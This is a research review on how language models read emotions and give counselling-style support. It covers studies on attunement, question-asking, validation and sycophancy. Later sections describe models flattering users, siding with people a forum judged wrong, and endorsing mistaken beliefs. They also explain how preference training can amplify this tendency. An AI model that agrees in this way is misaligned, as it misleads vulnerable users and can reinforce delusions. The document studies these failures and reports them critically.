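Only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted, as the data-annotation company Pareto points out in *Introducing AttuneBench*, so outside raters can only guess. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) therefore had 11 American adults label their own conversations with language models, 200 in all. Five of the participants reported at least one mental health diagnosis and six reported none.

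Each conversation had a topic randomly assigned from a list of 50, which ranged from debt and breakups to cooking. The participant talked to one of eight models for at least five exchanges, without knowing which model it was. They could tag any turn where their mood changed or was strong, using the 20 feeling words from the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a standard questionnaire.

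Afterwards, the participants reviewed every turn and answered yes-or-no questions about what the reply had done and what they would have wanted it to do, such as whether it asked a follow-up question. The model used those answers to write a second reply, and the participant then wrote the reply they would have liked to receive. Finally, the participants compared the three replies in pairs.

Eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then worked through the transcripts one turn at a time without seeing later turns. At every turn, each model drafted its own reply and predicted the participant's tags, answers and preferences. The table explains the main measures with invented examples.

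| Measure | Example | Range across the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion F1 (exact matches) | The participant tags "irritable" and "guilty". The model predicts "irritable", "upset" and "distressed". One of its three predictions is right, and it finds one of the two tags, which gives 0.40. | 0.106 to 0.141 |
| Emotion VA (near matches) | The participant tags "jittery" and the model predicts "nervous". F1 is 0, but the model earns partial credit because the two words are close in pleasantness and arousal. | 0.227 to 0.278 |
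| Observed behaviour | The participant answers ten questions about what the reply did. The model gives the same answer to eight, which gives 0.80. | 0.832 to 0.862 |
| Preferred behaviour | The questions now concern what the participant wanted. The model matches seven of ten answers, which gives 0.70. | 0.767 to 0.827 |
| Pairwise accuracy | The participant ranks the replies C, B, A and the model ranks them C, A, B. The model has two of the three pairs in the right order, which gives 0.67. | 0.450 to 0.646 |
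| Kendall's tau | With the same rankings, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. | −0.135 to 0.338 |
| Draft quality | A judge model marks the draft from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as tone. Marks of 6, 6, 5 and 7 average 6, which the scoring converts to a scale from 0 to 1. | 0.691 to 0.844 |

Lubrano and colleagues combine most of these measures into a composite score out of 100:

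Composite = 100 × (0.24E + 0.49V + 0.27H)

E is the average of the two emotion measures. V is the average of observed behaviour, preferred behaviour and pairwise accuracy. H covers the conversation as a whole and is the average of three scores. The first measures how many points the model's predictions differ from the participant's ratings of the chatbot's emotional skill. The second measures how well the model predicts the participant's mood at the end, but a model that always guesses nervousness two points too high is not penalised. The third covers four questions, such as what the participant had wanted from the conversation. If someone wanted both to vent and to sort out their feelings, a model that names only venting gets half credit.

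Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest composite score, 54.3, and Grok 4 had the lowest, 50.1. Claude's emotion scores average 0.194 and contribute 4.7 of a possible 24 points. Its V of 0.752 contributes 36.8 points, and H contributes 12.8. The composite is not a percentage of correct answers, and flipping a coin on the three parts of V would earn about 24 points.

Results differ more on the separate measures. Ten of the 11 models were practically tied on exact emotion matches, scoring between 0.133 and 0.141, while Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.106. Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which reply a participant would prefer, with a score of 0.646, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Five models had negative values of tau, so their rankings were slightly opposed to the participants'. The values were small for GPT-5.4 (−0.135), Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.127) and Grok 4 (−0.125), and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030)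 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015).

### Why recognising, predicting and replying came apart

A model that did well on one of these tasks did not reliably do well on the others. Across all 2,200 model–conversation pairs, pairwise accuracy correlated at 0.03 with exact emotion matches, 0.12 with draft quality and −0.10 with predicting preferred behaviour. Opus 4.7 ranked replies best but came last on the yes-or-no questions about what participants wanted. Mistral Large led on those questions but was barely above chance at ranking replies.

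This is partly because people with the same feeling can want different things. Two people may be equally irritated by praise at a funeral, but one wants sympathy and the other wants help wording a message to the relatives. The yes-or-no questions are also easier to answer from general knowledge. If most people want a reply to acknowledge their feelings, a model that always assumes this will often be right. To rank three replies, it has to judge how a specific person would react to the wording of each.

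Writing a reply takes another skill. Qwen 2.5 72B was the best at predicting how participants would rate the chatbot's emotional skill, but its own replies scored lowest. AttuneBench's website describes this as understanding the conversation but struggling to express that understanding. A single judge, Mistral Large, scored the replies, and it was also one of the 11 models, so these scores are weaker evidence than the participants' labels.

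Some of the poor rankings may be due to a bias towards polished, thorough replies, which would tend to make a model rank a plain human reply too low. One of the three replies was always the participant's own, and every model except Opus 4.6 favoured its own draft over the participant's version.

Some models also failed to identify what had gone wrong. Participants who rated a conversation poorly chose reasons from a list, such as the chatbot misunderstanding their feelings or giving unwanted advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never identified a correct reason and Opus 4.7 almost never did, but Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. The near-zero scores may reflect how Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 formatted their answers as well as poor judgement.

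### How well people do on the same task

Low scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison. In a small one by Lubrano and colleagues, three people made the same predictions for seven of the conversations. Their pairwise accuracies were 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722, compared with an average of 0.542 for the 11 models on those conversations. The people scored between 0.168 and 0.192 on exact emotion matches, which is low but higher than any model's score on the full set.

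One of the three was the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person matched their own earlier preferences only 60% of the time. This single case suggests that nobody could get close to a perfect score. On this limited evidence, models read people about as well as strangers reading the same transcript, or slightly worse, and neither does it well. A counsellor would have the advantage of being able to ask the client.

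The choice of words also lowers the emotion scores. The 20 PANAS words include "guilty", "irritable" and "jittery" but none for sadness, loneliness or relief, so the bereaved woman could have tagged her irritation or guilt but not her relief.

All 11 models tracked feelings less well in participants with a mental health diagnosis, and the near-match score fell from 0.310 to 0.202. This would matter for counselling if it held up, but only five participants had a diagnosis, and Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the PANAS words suit some of them poorly. The score was also lower in conversations that left people feeling worse (0.195) than in those that left them feeling better (0.287), although the same models were slightly better at predicting preferred replies when a participant's mood had worsened.

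The benchmark differs greatly from therapy in other ways. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was not a therapy tool, many topics were ordinary, and only 38 of the 200 conversations ran beyond six turns. The sample is also narrow. Three participants supplied 128 of the conversations, and 119 of the 200 were with an old model, GPT-4o mini. The research teams belong to two companies, Pareto and Thoughtful, and the participants were from Pareto's annotation team. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* lists the same 11 models, so it has no scores for models released in the second half of 2026.

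*HEART* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the models. For each of 300 emotional support dialogues, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 wrote the next reply. Raters who did not know the source preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%; the rest were ties. Language models also scored the replies for attunement, defined as tracking the details and emotional signals in the dialogue. They put GPT-5 at 91.3 on a percentile scale and the best human writer at 51.2.

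However, when the judges disagreed with human raters, they more often favoured warm replies that did not fit the dialogue. People were still better at shifting tone and naming tension, especially when the person seeking support resisted, but only 20 of the 300 dialogues tested this. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose Polaris model came second overall.

### What users notice from turn to turn

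*SENSE-7* (2025) reports ratings from people who had just used the chatbot they were judging, whereas the newer models in AttuneBench never talked to the participants. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with chatbots built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. About 30% of the conversations concerned personal issues. After each conversation, the employees rated the empathy of every reply and then of the conversation as a whole.

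Users rated conversations with at least one poor reply about 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, a large effect, after adjustment for the chatbot, the person and the topic. One poor reply may well spoil the impression left by several good ones, though someone who was already annoyed would probably mark down both the reply and the conversation. Reply length seems to have helped models in ratings by outsiders, but it made no significant difference to these users' ratings.

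The employees' comments include an example of the chatbot missing a user's feelings. One employee told the chatbot they were worried about making progress on several projects, and it answered with seven productivity tips. When the employee called this "kind of overwhelming", the chatbot apologised and offered three more tips, which the employee found superficial. The employee had put both feelings in writing, so recognising them did not depend on hearing a tone of voice.

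Outsiders have trouble inferring users' ratings from a transcript. GPT-4o, given the full conversations and a scoring guide, matched the users' overall rating level in 48.7% of cases. Always guessing the most common level would have been right in 47%.

### Losing track of earlier messages and sessions

Users also notice whether a chatbot remembers what they told it. One person in *SENSE-7* felt heard when the chatbot later brought up that they had mentioned cutting the dog's walks short. Users rated relational continuity, the use of such earlier details, "very poor" more often than any other aspect of empathy, although in only 2.2% of the turns that they rated on every aspect.

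Lubrano and colleagues found that the models' accuracy in judging what a reply had done fell slightly, from 0.866 in the first third of a conversation to 0.832 in the last. Their tracking of emotions did not decline in the same way. No conversation was longer than 11 turns, so these figures are weak evidence of how well models would read someone who confides in a chatbot for hours.

Change over weeks or months is harder to follow. In *LongCounsel-8*, Li, He and Wu (2026) tested whether software could track depression over five counselling sessions, using 7,749 simulated courses of counselling in which language models played both client and counsellor. Every client had a preset score for each session on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. Five existing methods estimated the scores from the transcripts. None estimated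 the changes between sessions better than assuming that nobody had changed, and none caught more than 40% of the occasions when a client's score crossed 10.

A method can estimate a client's score in each session fairly closely and still miss the change between sessions. Suppose a client's score improves from 14 to 8, and the software estimates 12 and then 11. The estimates are off by only two and three points, but they show an improvement of one point instead of six and miss the client's drop below the cutoff. Giving the methods earlier sessions as input reduced their average error, but mainly because they then predicted smaller changes, which made them miss more improvements.

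About half of the simulated clients stayed stable, so predicting no change for every client gives an average error that is hard to beat. The methods were also assessment tools, whereas a chatbot could ask the client directly. But the methods had full transcripts, and a chatbot that keeps only a few notes would have much less to compare.

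## Asking questions before giving advice

A chatbot that is unsure what a client feels, or what kind of help the client wants, can ask. Counsellors do this routinely, usually before they suggest anything. Language models can also ask good questions, but the studies so far suggest they ask fewer than therapists and give advice sooner.

### What a question is for

In another invented example, a man writes, "My sister asked if Mum could move in with us and I said yes on the spot. I've hardly slept since." A chatbot might reply that this sounds stressful and that his generosity shows how much he cares, then suggest a care rota with his sister, respite care, setting house rules early and no screens before bed. A counsellor might write, "You said yes on the spot. What has been keeping you awake?"

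He answers that he hasn't told his wife. None of the chatbot's suggestions addresses this. The counsellor may have assumed that he was dreading the work of looking after his mother, and asking the question was an easy way to check. A further question, such as "What do you think she'll say?", leaves him to decide whether to tell his wife tonight or ring his sister first.

Therapists interviewed for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) gave several reasons for asking questions before giving advice. One said that people are more likely to believe conclusions they reach themselves. Another wanted clients to understand how they had approached a decision so they could reuse the approach. Advice given too early may also be impossible to follow. One therapist described traditional families where nobody argues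 with the father. A client from such a family who is told to reason with him learns that the adviser has not understood, and may stop talking.

These are mostly professional judgements. Scholich and colleagues cite evidence that questions that draw out a client's own reasoning work better than directive advice. However, the effects of specific therapist behaviours are often poorly understood, according to *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026). The case for asking first is strong when advice depends on facts the client has not yet given. The case that asking more questions helps people recover is weaker.

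### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

Scholich and colleagues also compared therapists' and chatbots' replies to the same clients. They scripted two scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, a man is caught between his girlfriend and his family. In the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety, then discloses suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists, with 3 to 49 years of experience, typed a reply to each message before seeing the next.

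Seven chatbots received the same messages in May 2024. Three were general assistants (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet), two were companion apps (Replika and Pi), and two were character platforms (Character.ai and Chai). Two raters labelled each message using a standard list of therapeutic interventions. The table gives the averages per interaction. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if therapists and chatbots did not differ, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant.

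| What the messages did | Therapists | Chatbots | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.003 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Affirmed something the client was doing or saying | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.045 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
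| Named the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| Disclosed the speaker's own feelings or experience of the session | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| Total words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 | 0.002 |

Therapists asked for elaboration about twice as often as they made suggestions, while the reverse was true of the chatbots. The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as many words, which gave them more room for both advice and questions, so length cannot explain why they asked fewer questions. They named feelings exactly as often as the therapists did. The difference in self-disclosure was not significant and could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it among the things therapists did more.

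The therapists then read the transcripts from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which was which. They praised the validation and the reflections, and one said that ChatGPT's opening sounded much like a therapist's. But all of them noticed how much advice the chatbots gave. One compared Replika to a trainee who wants to help and so tells clients what to do. Another pointed out that nobody had established whether the man met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Pi had still told him that he deserved someone who respected him, and a third therapist thought this unfair to the girlfriend, whose side had not been heard.

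The therapists found Pi and Replika, which wrote shorter messages, more conversational than ChatGPT, and one guessed that the client was getting bored with ChatGPT. They ranked ChatGPT last of the three on the family scenario, although the differences were not significant, and first on the scenario with suicidal thoughts, where the differences were significant.

Asking questions first is compatible with being direct when a client is in danger. Therapists said that in an emergency they ask blunt questions about plans, means and past attempts, and tell the client what to do. The chatbots were directive about family quarrels but became tentative when the client was in danger. Only three of the seven gave a specific telephone number, and two of those did not give it until two messages after the client disclosed suicidal thoughts.

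The study's main weakness is that the clients' messages were scripted, so no question ever received an answer. A therapist who asked how long the couple had been together saw only the next message in the script. A chatbot might have given less advice if its questions had been answered, or it might have continued as before, and the study cannot show which. The therapists also had to type their replies and spent about 20 minutes on both scenarios, which may partly explain why their replies were short. The chatbot versions are now well out of date.

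### Live sessions scored on a scale for human therapists

In a newer study, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, real people talked to a chatbot and could answer its questions. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues recruited 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, whose typical problems were worrying, perfectionism and anxiety about giving presentations. According to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, each student had one 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Student and chatbot exchanged 49 messages on average.

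A second model tracked the conversation and the time in the background. It prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to working out the problem, then to applying a technique, and then to closing the session. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which is widely used to assess human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 counts as adequate.

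The chatbot reached the pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. For comparison, the researchers pooled earlier studies of human therapists. The therapists averaged 40.3, just above the pass mark, and the chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, slightly below it. The gap was statistically significant, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which human studies one trusts. The chatbot trailed the therapists in the six studies of high methodological quality by only 0.08 standard deviations, which was not significant, and it outscored those in five medium-quality studies by 0.52. Most of the overall shortfall must therefore come from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest ones. These figures don't show that the chatbot is clearly worse than human therapists at running a session.

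The model scored higher than human therapists on general skills, such as communicating empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but did worse on the techniques specific to the therapy. It had trouble identifying a student's key beliefs, guiding the student to their own discoveries, and fitting its strategy to the individual. All three depend on asking the right question and using the answer. Scholich and colleagues report that in *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), which compared whole sessions by a language model and by human peer counsellors, the model also kept closer to the method than the peer counsellors did. Models seem better at following a method than at adapting it to a client.

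The comparison with human therapists is indirect, because the chatbot and the therapists did not see the same clients. The raters also knew they were judging a chatbot, and the scale was designed for recorded speech. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes a direct comparison in which a psychiatrist experienced in CBT consistently scored better than ChatGPT at delivering it by text. But one experienced psychiatrist is a higher standard than the average therapist.

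### Questions become narrower as a conversation goes on

Sessions can also change as they continue. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, client messages from real counselling conversations. They prompted each model only to be a helpful assistant, with no instructions to act as a counsellor. Trained clinical reviewers then marked the passages in each reply that contained questions, advice or validation.

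Every model averaged less than one question for every two replies, and the questions were more likely to be closed than open. A closed question, such as "Are you worried about the cost?", can be answered with yes, no or a choice from a list. An open question, such as "What worries you most?", allows an answer the counsellor has not thought of. The man whose mother is moving in could mention his wife in answer to the open question, but he would have to bring her up unprompted after the closed one.

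Across ten turns, all five models asked fewer open questions. Their scores rose by 0.20 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more closed. Some narrowing is to be expected in good counselling too, since a counsellor knows more by the tenth turn, but here it came with more directive passages in several models, and the reviewers saw it as a move away from the client's own reflection.

The models differed widely, though the averages make this easy to miss. Over whole conversations, Claude scored 0.24 on this scale, while Llama, Gemini and Qwen scored between 0.67 and 0.82, so closed questioning is not inevitable in language models. Badawi and colleagues use the term "cognitive atrophy" for replies that may take over a person's own thinking. They measured only the replies, so their results do not show that anyone's thinking suffered. The clients had originally been talking to human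 counsellors, so they never answered the models' questions.

### Whether a prompt can slow a model down

One objection is that these models might well ask questions before giving advice if a system prompt told them to.

*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (Sobowale and Humphrey, 2025) gives this objection some support. In June 2024, the researchers tested the four most popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's store, where members of the public publish versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. They played clients with depression in 16 conversations. The chatbots asked probing questions in every conversation, such as how exactly the depression had been getting worse, and almost always offered a list of coping strategies. Two had cognitive behavioural therapy in their names but used none of its techniques. The scoring recorded only whether a chatbot had asked probing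 questions, not whether the questions came early enough or affected the advice. The study also didn't compare these chatbots with ordinary ChatGPT, so their instructions may not be the reason they asked questions.

A much more thorough attempt had mixed results. Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026), in *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, spent about two and a half months preparing a version of ChatGPT for systemic therapy, which treats a problem as part of a pattern between people rather than a fault in one of them. They gave it textbooks, ethical guidelines and transcripts of six sessions, and wrote rules for particular situations, with examples of good and bad responses. The rules included going at the client's pace, being silent at times and not making quick assumptions.

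A 24-year-old graduate student then spent an hour writing to it about her relationship. Twelve experienced supervisors of couple and family therapists read the transcript, believing the therapist was human. Only one identified it as an AI. Ten of the others guessed the therapist had no more than 500 hours of experience with clients.

The supervisors thought the chatbot asked fairly good questions. They gave its relational questions, which explore what happens between two people, 5.17 out of 7 for effectiveness, the highest score for any technique. Its circular questions, which ask how each person's behaviour affects the other's, scored 5.09. A circular question to the man in the example might be, "When you go quiet about your mother, what does your wife do?" Attunement scored lower, at 4.45. The chatbot averaged 3.91 on a scale of systemic therapy skills that runs from 0 to 6.

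But every supervisor criticised its pacing. One said it followed an interpretation immediately with another question, leaving no time to see how the interpretation had affected the client. Another objected that it asked her to choose from a few emotions it had picked out, which could lead it to miss what she actually felt. A third thought it used more words than she did. The prompts had produced questions, but too quickly. This differs from the fault Scholich and colleagues found, and counting questions would not reveal it.

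Erdem and colleagues report that detailed instructions could not stop the model from constantly mirroring and validating the client. They also told it to end the session after 50 minutes, but it never did, and would have continued for as long as the client did. Herbener and colleagues avoided this timing problem by using separate software to track the time. A system built around the model may therefore control timing better than a longer prompt, although nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

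This evidence comes from one client, one session and one version of ChatGPT, with no human therapist for comparison. It shows only that careful prompting can fail to fix pacing. A proper test would compare the same model with and without an instruction to ask questions first, using similar clients, and measure when the model gives advice and how the clients respond.

### Why models turn to advice so early

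The most likely cause is training on raters' preferences, which may reward a full answer over a short question. None of these studies tested this, which would require comparing the same model's questions before and after that training. Erdem and colleagues inferred a related explanation from how the model behaved. They say their instructions operated within OpenAI's own, and the model fell back on its usual behaviour when the two conflicted.

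Rating replies one at a time may add to the problem, because raters tend to favour longer replies and cannot see whether a question would have helped later in the conversation. No one has tested whether such ratings have made models ask fewer questions.

The way chat software handles turn-taking may also encourage early advice. In a room, a counsellor can nod, wait, or say three words and let the client go on. A chatbot normally sends one reply to each message and then does nothing until the user writes again. If the user never returns, any advice left for a later reply is lost, which is a reason to put everything into the first one. This explanation, too, is plausible but untested in these studies. Scholich and colleagues add a simpler one, that general assistants offer information and solutions because companies design them to.

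### People who want advice

Some people want advice and would find a series of open questions irritating. The student in Erdem and colleagues' study gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 for satisfaction and felt she understood her relationship better. She found it less directive than her own therapist. Her main suggestion was to make its answers longer and more comprehensive, nearly the opposite of what the supervisors wanted.

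Her view matters because she was the person being helped, but it is one person's view after one session, and other users have complained about getting too much advice. The employee in *SENSE-7* who called a list of productivity tips overwhelming got three more tips. In AttuneBench, people could cite unwanted advice as a reason for rating a conversation poorly. Neither always giving advice nor always withholding it would work for both the student and the employee.

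Badawi and colleagues found that models used more careful language when a client disclosed something risky, but how strongly a client was seeking a solution had little effect on how the models replied. Much of their advice therefore seems to be a default rather than a response to what the person wants. Much of the criticism would be weaker if models gave advice mainly when people asked for it.

A counsellor can usually find out whether a client wants advice by asking, "Would some ideas help, or would you rather talk it through first?" The counsellor can also invite a response to the advice itself. One therapist interviewed by Scholich and colleagues described offering a client several options and then asking what the client thought of them. If the man with the sleepless nights writes, "Just tell me how to break it to my wife", another open question would be as poorly attuned as the care rota.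 The counsellor could instead suggest an opening line and ask whether he can imagine himself saying it.

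## Fitting validation to what the client has said

When a client explains what is wrong, a counsellor has to decide how much of the account to affirm. Suppose the man whose mother is moving in adds, "I feel completely cornered. My sister planned this. She rang when she knew I'd be on my own." A chatbot could validate his feeling by answering, "You had to decide on the spot, so it makes sense that you feel cornered." If it answers, "She manipulated you," it endorses a belief about his sister when his only evidence so far is the timing of a phone call.

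He may well prefer to hear that she manipulated him. But the chatbot has only his side of the story, and he may act on what it says. A counsellor could take the feeling seriously and leave the belief open by adding, "I can't tell what she intended. What did she say when she rang?"

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) gives a starker example, in which a user insists that the earth is flat and says their peers have just humiliated them for it. A good reply would state plainly that the earth is round and still be kind about the humiliation. Distinguishing between comforting the user and agreeing with the belief matters most when the belief is a delusion, because agreement could strengthen it.

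### Stock sympathy and excessive agreement

"I'm sorry to hear that" fits almost any sad message, so it doesn't show the client that anyone has understood this one. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, write that such replies are often inadequate for people who suppress their emotions or live with long-term stress. To validate a feeling, the listener has to know what it is. The opposite error is to agree more strongly than the person's account supports, as the chatbot does when it decides the sister is at fault.

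Some models also validate too often. Pang and colleagues gave two small models emotional conversations in English and Japanese, and asked at each point whether the next reply should validate the speaker. The human listeners had done so about 36% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that Llama 3.1 8B chose validation about 90% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano about 69%. Software had labelled most of the human replies, and people agreed only moderately about when validation was appropriate, so some of the extra validation may have been reasonable. Larger models may do better.

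### The MATE studies

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, found both errors in text chats between Korean adults and GPT-4o. Each participant and the model answered 33 questions from a procedure that psychologists developed to make strangers feel close. The questions came in three stages of 11, each lasting about 15 minutes. Early questions asked whom the participant would like as a dinner guest, and late ones asked about crying in front of someone or sharing a personal problem.

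Hong and colleagues also varied how much the model resembled the participant. Each participant first filled in a profile covering personality, values and interests, mostly on seven-point scales. Some then talked to a model whose persona was given the same answers. Others got an inverted persona, in which a 6 became a 2, or a neutral one with the middle answer throughout.

After each stage, participants answered two questions about how close they felt to their partner and two about how much they liked it as a collaborator. The researchers avoided asking about empathy directly because that might have prompted participants to judge it. Instead, they interviewed everyone at the end and sorted the comments into themes. They also searched the model's replies for formal wording, colloquial wording and agreement markers such as "I agree" and "that's right".

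In Study 1, 29 people aged 19 to 28 received GPT-4o's ordinary replies, and many found the validation generic. One said the model picked keywords from their messages and returned surface-level empathy. The same person noticed that nearly every reply ended by suggesting the next question. Another described becoming depressed while stuck at home during the pandemic and then having a difficult period away from university. GPT-4o replied that they seemed to have been through a lot, said it was glad they now enjoyed their club activities, and asked whether to move on.

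Closeness nevertheless rose at every stage. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the act of disclosing, which the procedure relies on. No participants answered the questions alone or with a human partner, so the study cannot show how much the model's replies contributed. Participants also felt closer to an inverted persona than to a matched one, which suggests that resemblance alone did not increase closeness.

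Study 2 added a rewriting step for 53 new participants. GPT-4o drafted each reply, checked it against a list of rules and rewrote it if necessary before the participant saw it. The rules called for a more casual style and banned questions about the participant's opinion. They allowed empathy or advice only when the participant's worry fitted the model's persona.

| | Study 1: ordinary replies | Study 2: rewritten replies |
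|---|---|---|
| Average closeness after the first stage (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 2.87 |
| Colloquial markers | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Formal markers | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Agreement markers, matched persona | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agreement markers, inverted persona | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Matched-persona participants who found the model too positive or agreeable | 1 of 13 | 10 of 16 |

The new replies sounded much more natural, and some participants were surprised at how human the model seemed. The replies initially scored higher on closeness, but by the third stage the difference had shrunk and could easily have been due to chance. The complaints also changed, with one participant calling the model "almost too inhumanly positive" and saying they would not want to spend time with such a person.

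Agreement markers rose by 98% with the matched persona and by 25% with the inverted one. Hong and colleagues suggest that the empathy rule caused the difference, because a matched persona shares more of the participant's worries and so has more occasions to sympathise. But the matched group rose further because it had started lower, and both groups ended at about 0.20. The amount of agreement therefore cannot by itself explain why complaints were concentrated among people with a matched persona. The word list missed many expressions of agreement, but the overall rise seems real, because two people who checked 200 replies found agreement in 44% of those from Study 1 and 70% of those from Study 2.

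The paper's most striking figure, 62.5%, is the share of participants in the last row of the table (10 of 16). It comes from interviews and does not mean that 62.5% of replies were too agreeable. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether a standard single-reply score would have revealed the problem. They applied the empathy scheme by Sharma, Miner and colleagues to the conversations of 29 people from Study 2. Twenty had described the model's empathy as hollow, excessive or unconditional, and nine had described a good fit. The median scores were almost identical, at 0.303 for the poor fits and 0.313 for the good ones, and none of the three component scores separated the groups. The exploration score was close to zero in both groups, which is unsurprising because the rules banned questions. The scheme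 did not identify the poor fits here, although the comparison used English translations and could have missed a moderate difference between such small groups.

The studies are also limited because they used an old model, GPT-4o, and only young Korean participants. The participants were getting to know a partner that also talked about itself, whereas a counselling client usually wants help with a problem. The two studies used separate samples, so some of the differences between their results may come from the participants rather than the rewriting. The rewriting rules were also applied together, so the ban on questions may have mattered as much as the rule about empathy, since a model that cannot ask questions has fewer alternatives to agreeing. Testing the rules one at a time would settle this.

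### How training on preferences can produce sycophancy

Other models agree too readily without such rewriting. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a test of social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. The test includes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, eight models sided with the writer 42% of the time on average.

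One likely cause is training on human preferences, in which a second model, the reward model, scores responses in place of the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this training can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency.

In a simple invented case, users hold a mistaken belief, and raters choose the reply that agrees with it over the reply that corrects it 60% of the time. The reward model looks for scores that reproduce these choices. In the usual formula, if agreement scores *d* points more than correction, then

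Probability that raters prefer agreement = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A probability of 60% gives *d* = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the chatbot to score well without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Under ideal conditions, each reply ends up with a probability proportional to

Earlier probability × e^(β × score)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The odds of agreeing are therefore multiplied by 1.5 when β is 1, and by 1.5 five times over when β is 5. If the chatbot used to agree with the mistaken belief in 30% of its replies, it now agrees in 39% with the gentle push and 76% with the hard one. If raters had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, the hard push would have cut agreement to about 5%. Training on preferences thus amplifies the raters' taste, whichever way it leans.

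Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and fell on the rest.

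### How strongly people prefer agreement

The argument depends on what raters prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Other things being equal, people also preferred truthful replies.

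A larger analysis from Meta found a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how far each reply agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the most common result in all three collections was a tie. Much of the preference was for agreeing with correct claims, which is not a fault in a reply.

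The results were less reassuring for mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, which are probably common when people describe their quarrels. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, the gap for these claims was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, it was −2.3 points, meaning participants slightly preferred less agreement. A chatbot's training may therefore depend heavily on whose preferences the developer collects and how.

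Developers also use language models as raters, which can introduce the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a copy trained with a judge whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

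### Sycophancy from earlier training

Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, because models are often sycophantic before it begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate good answers to many requests. After that stage, the models already scored at least 92% as high on three sycophancy tests as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Whoever wrote the example answers may have shared the raters' preference for agreement, but the study did not test this.

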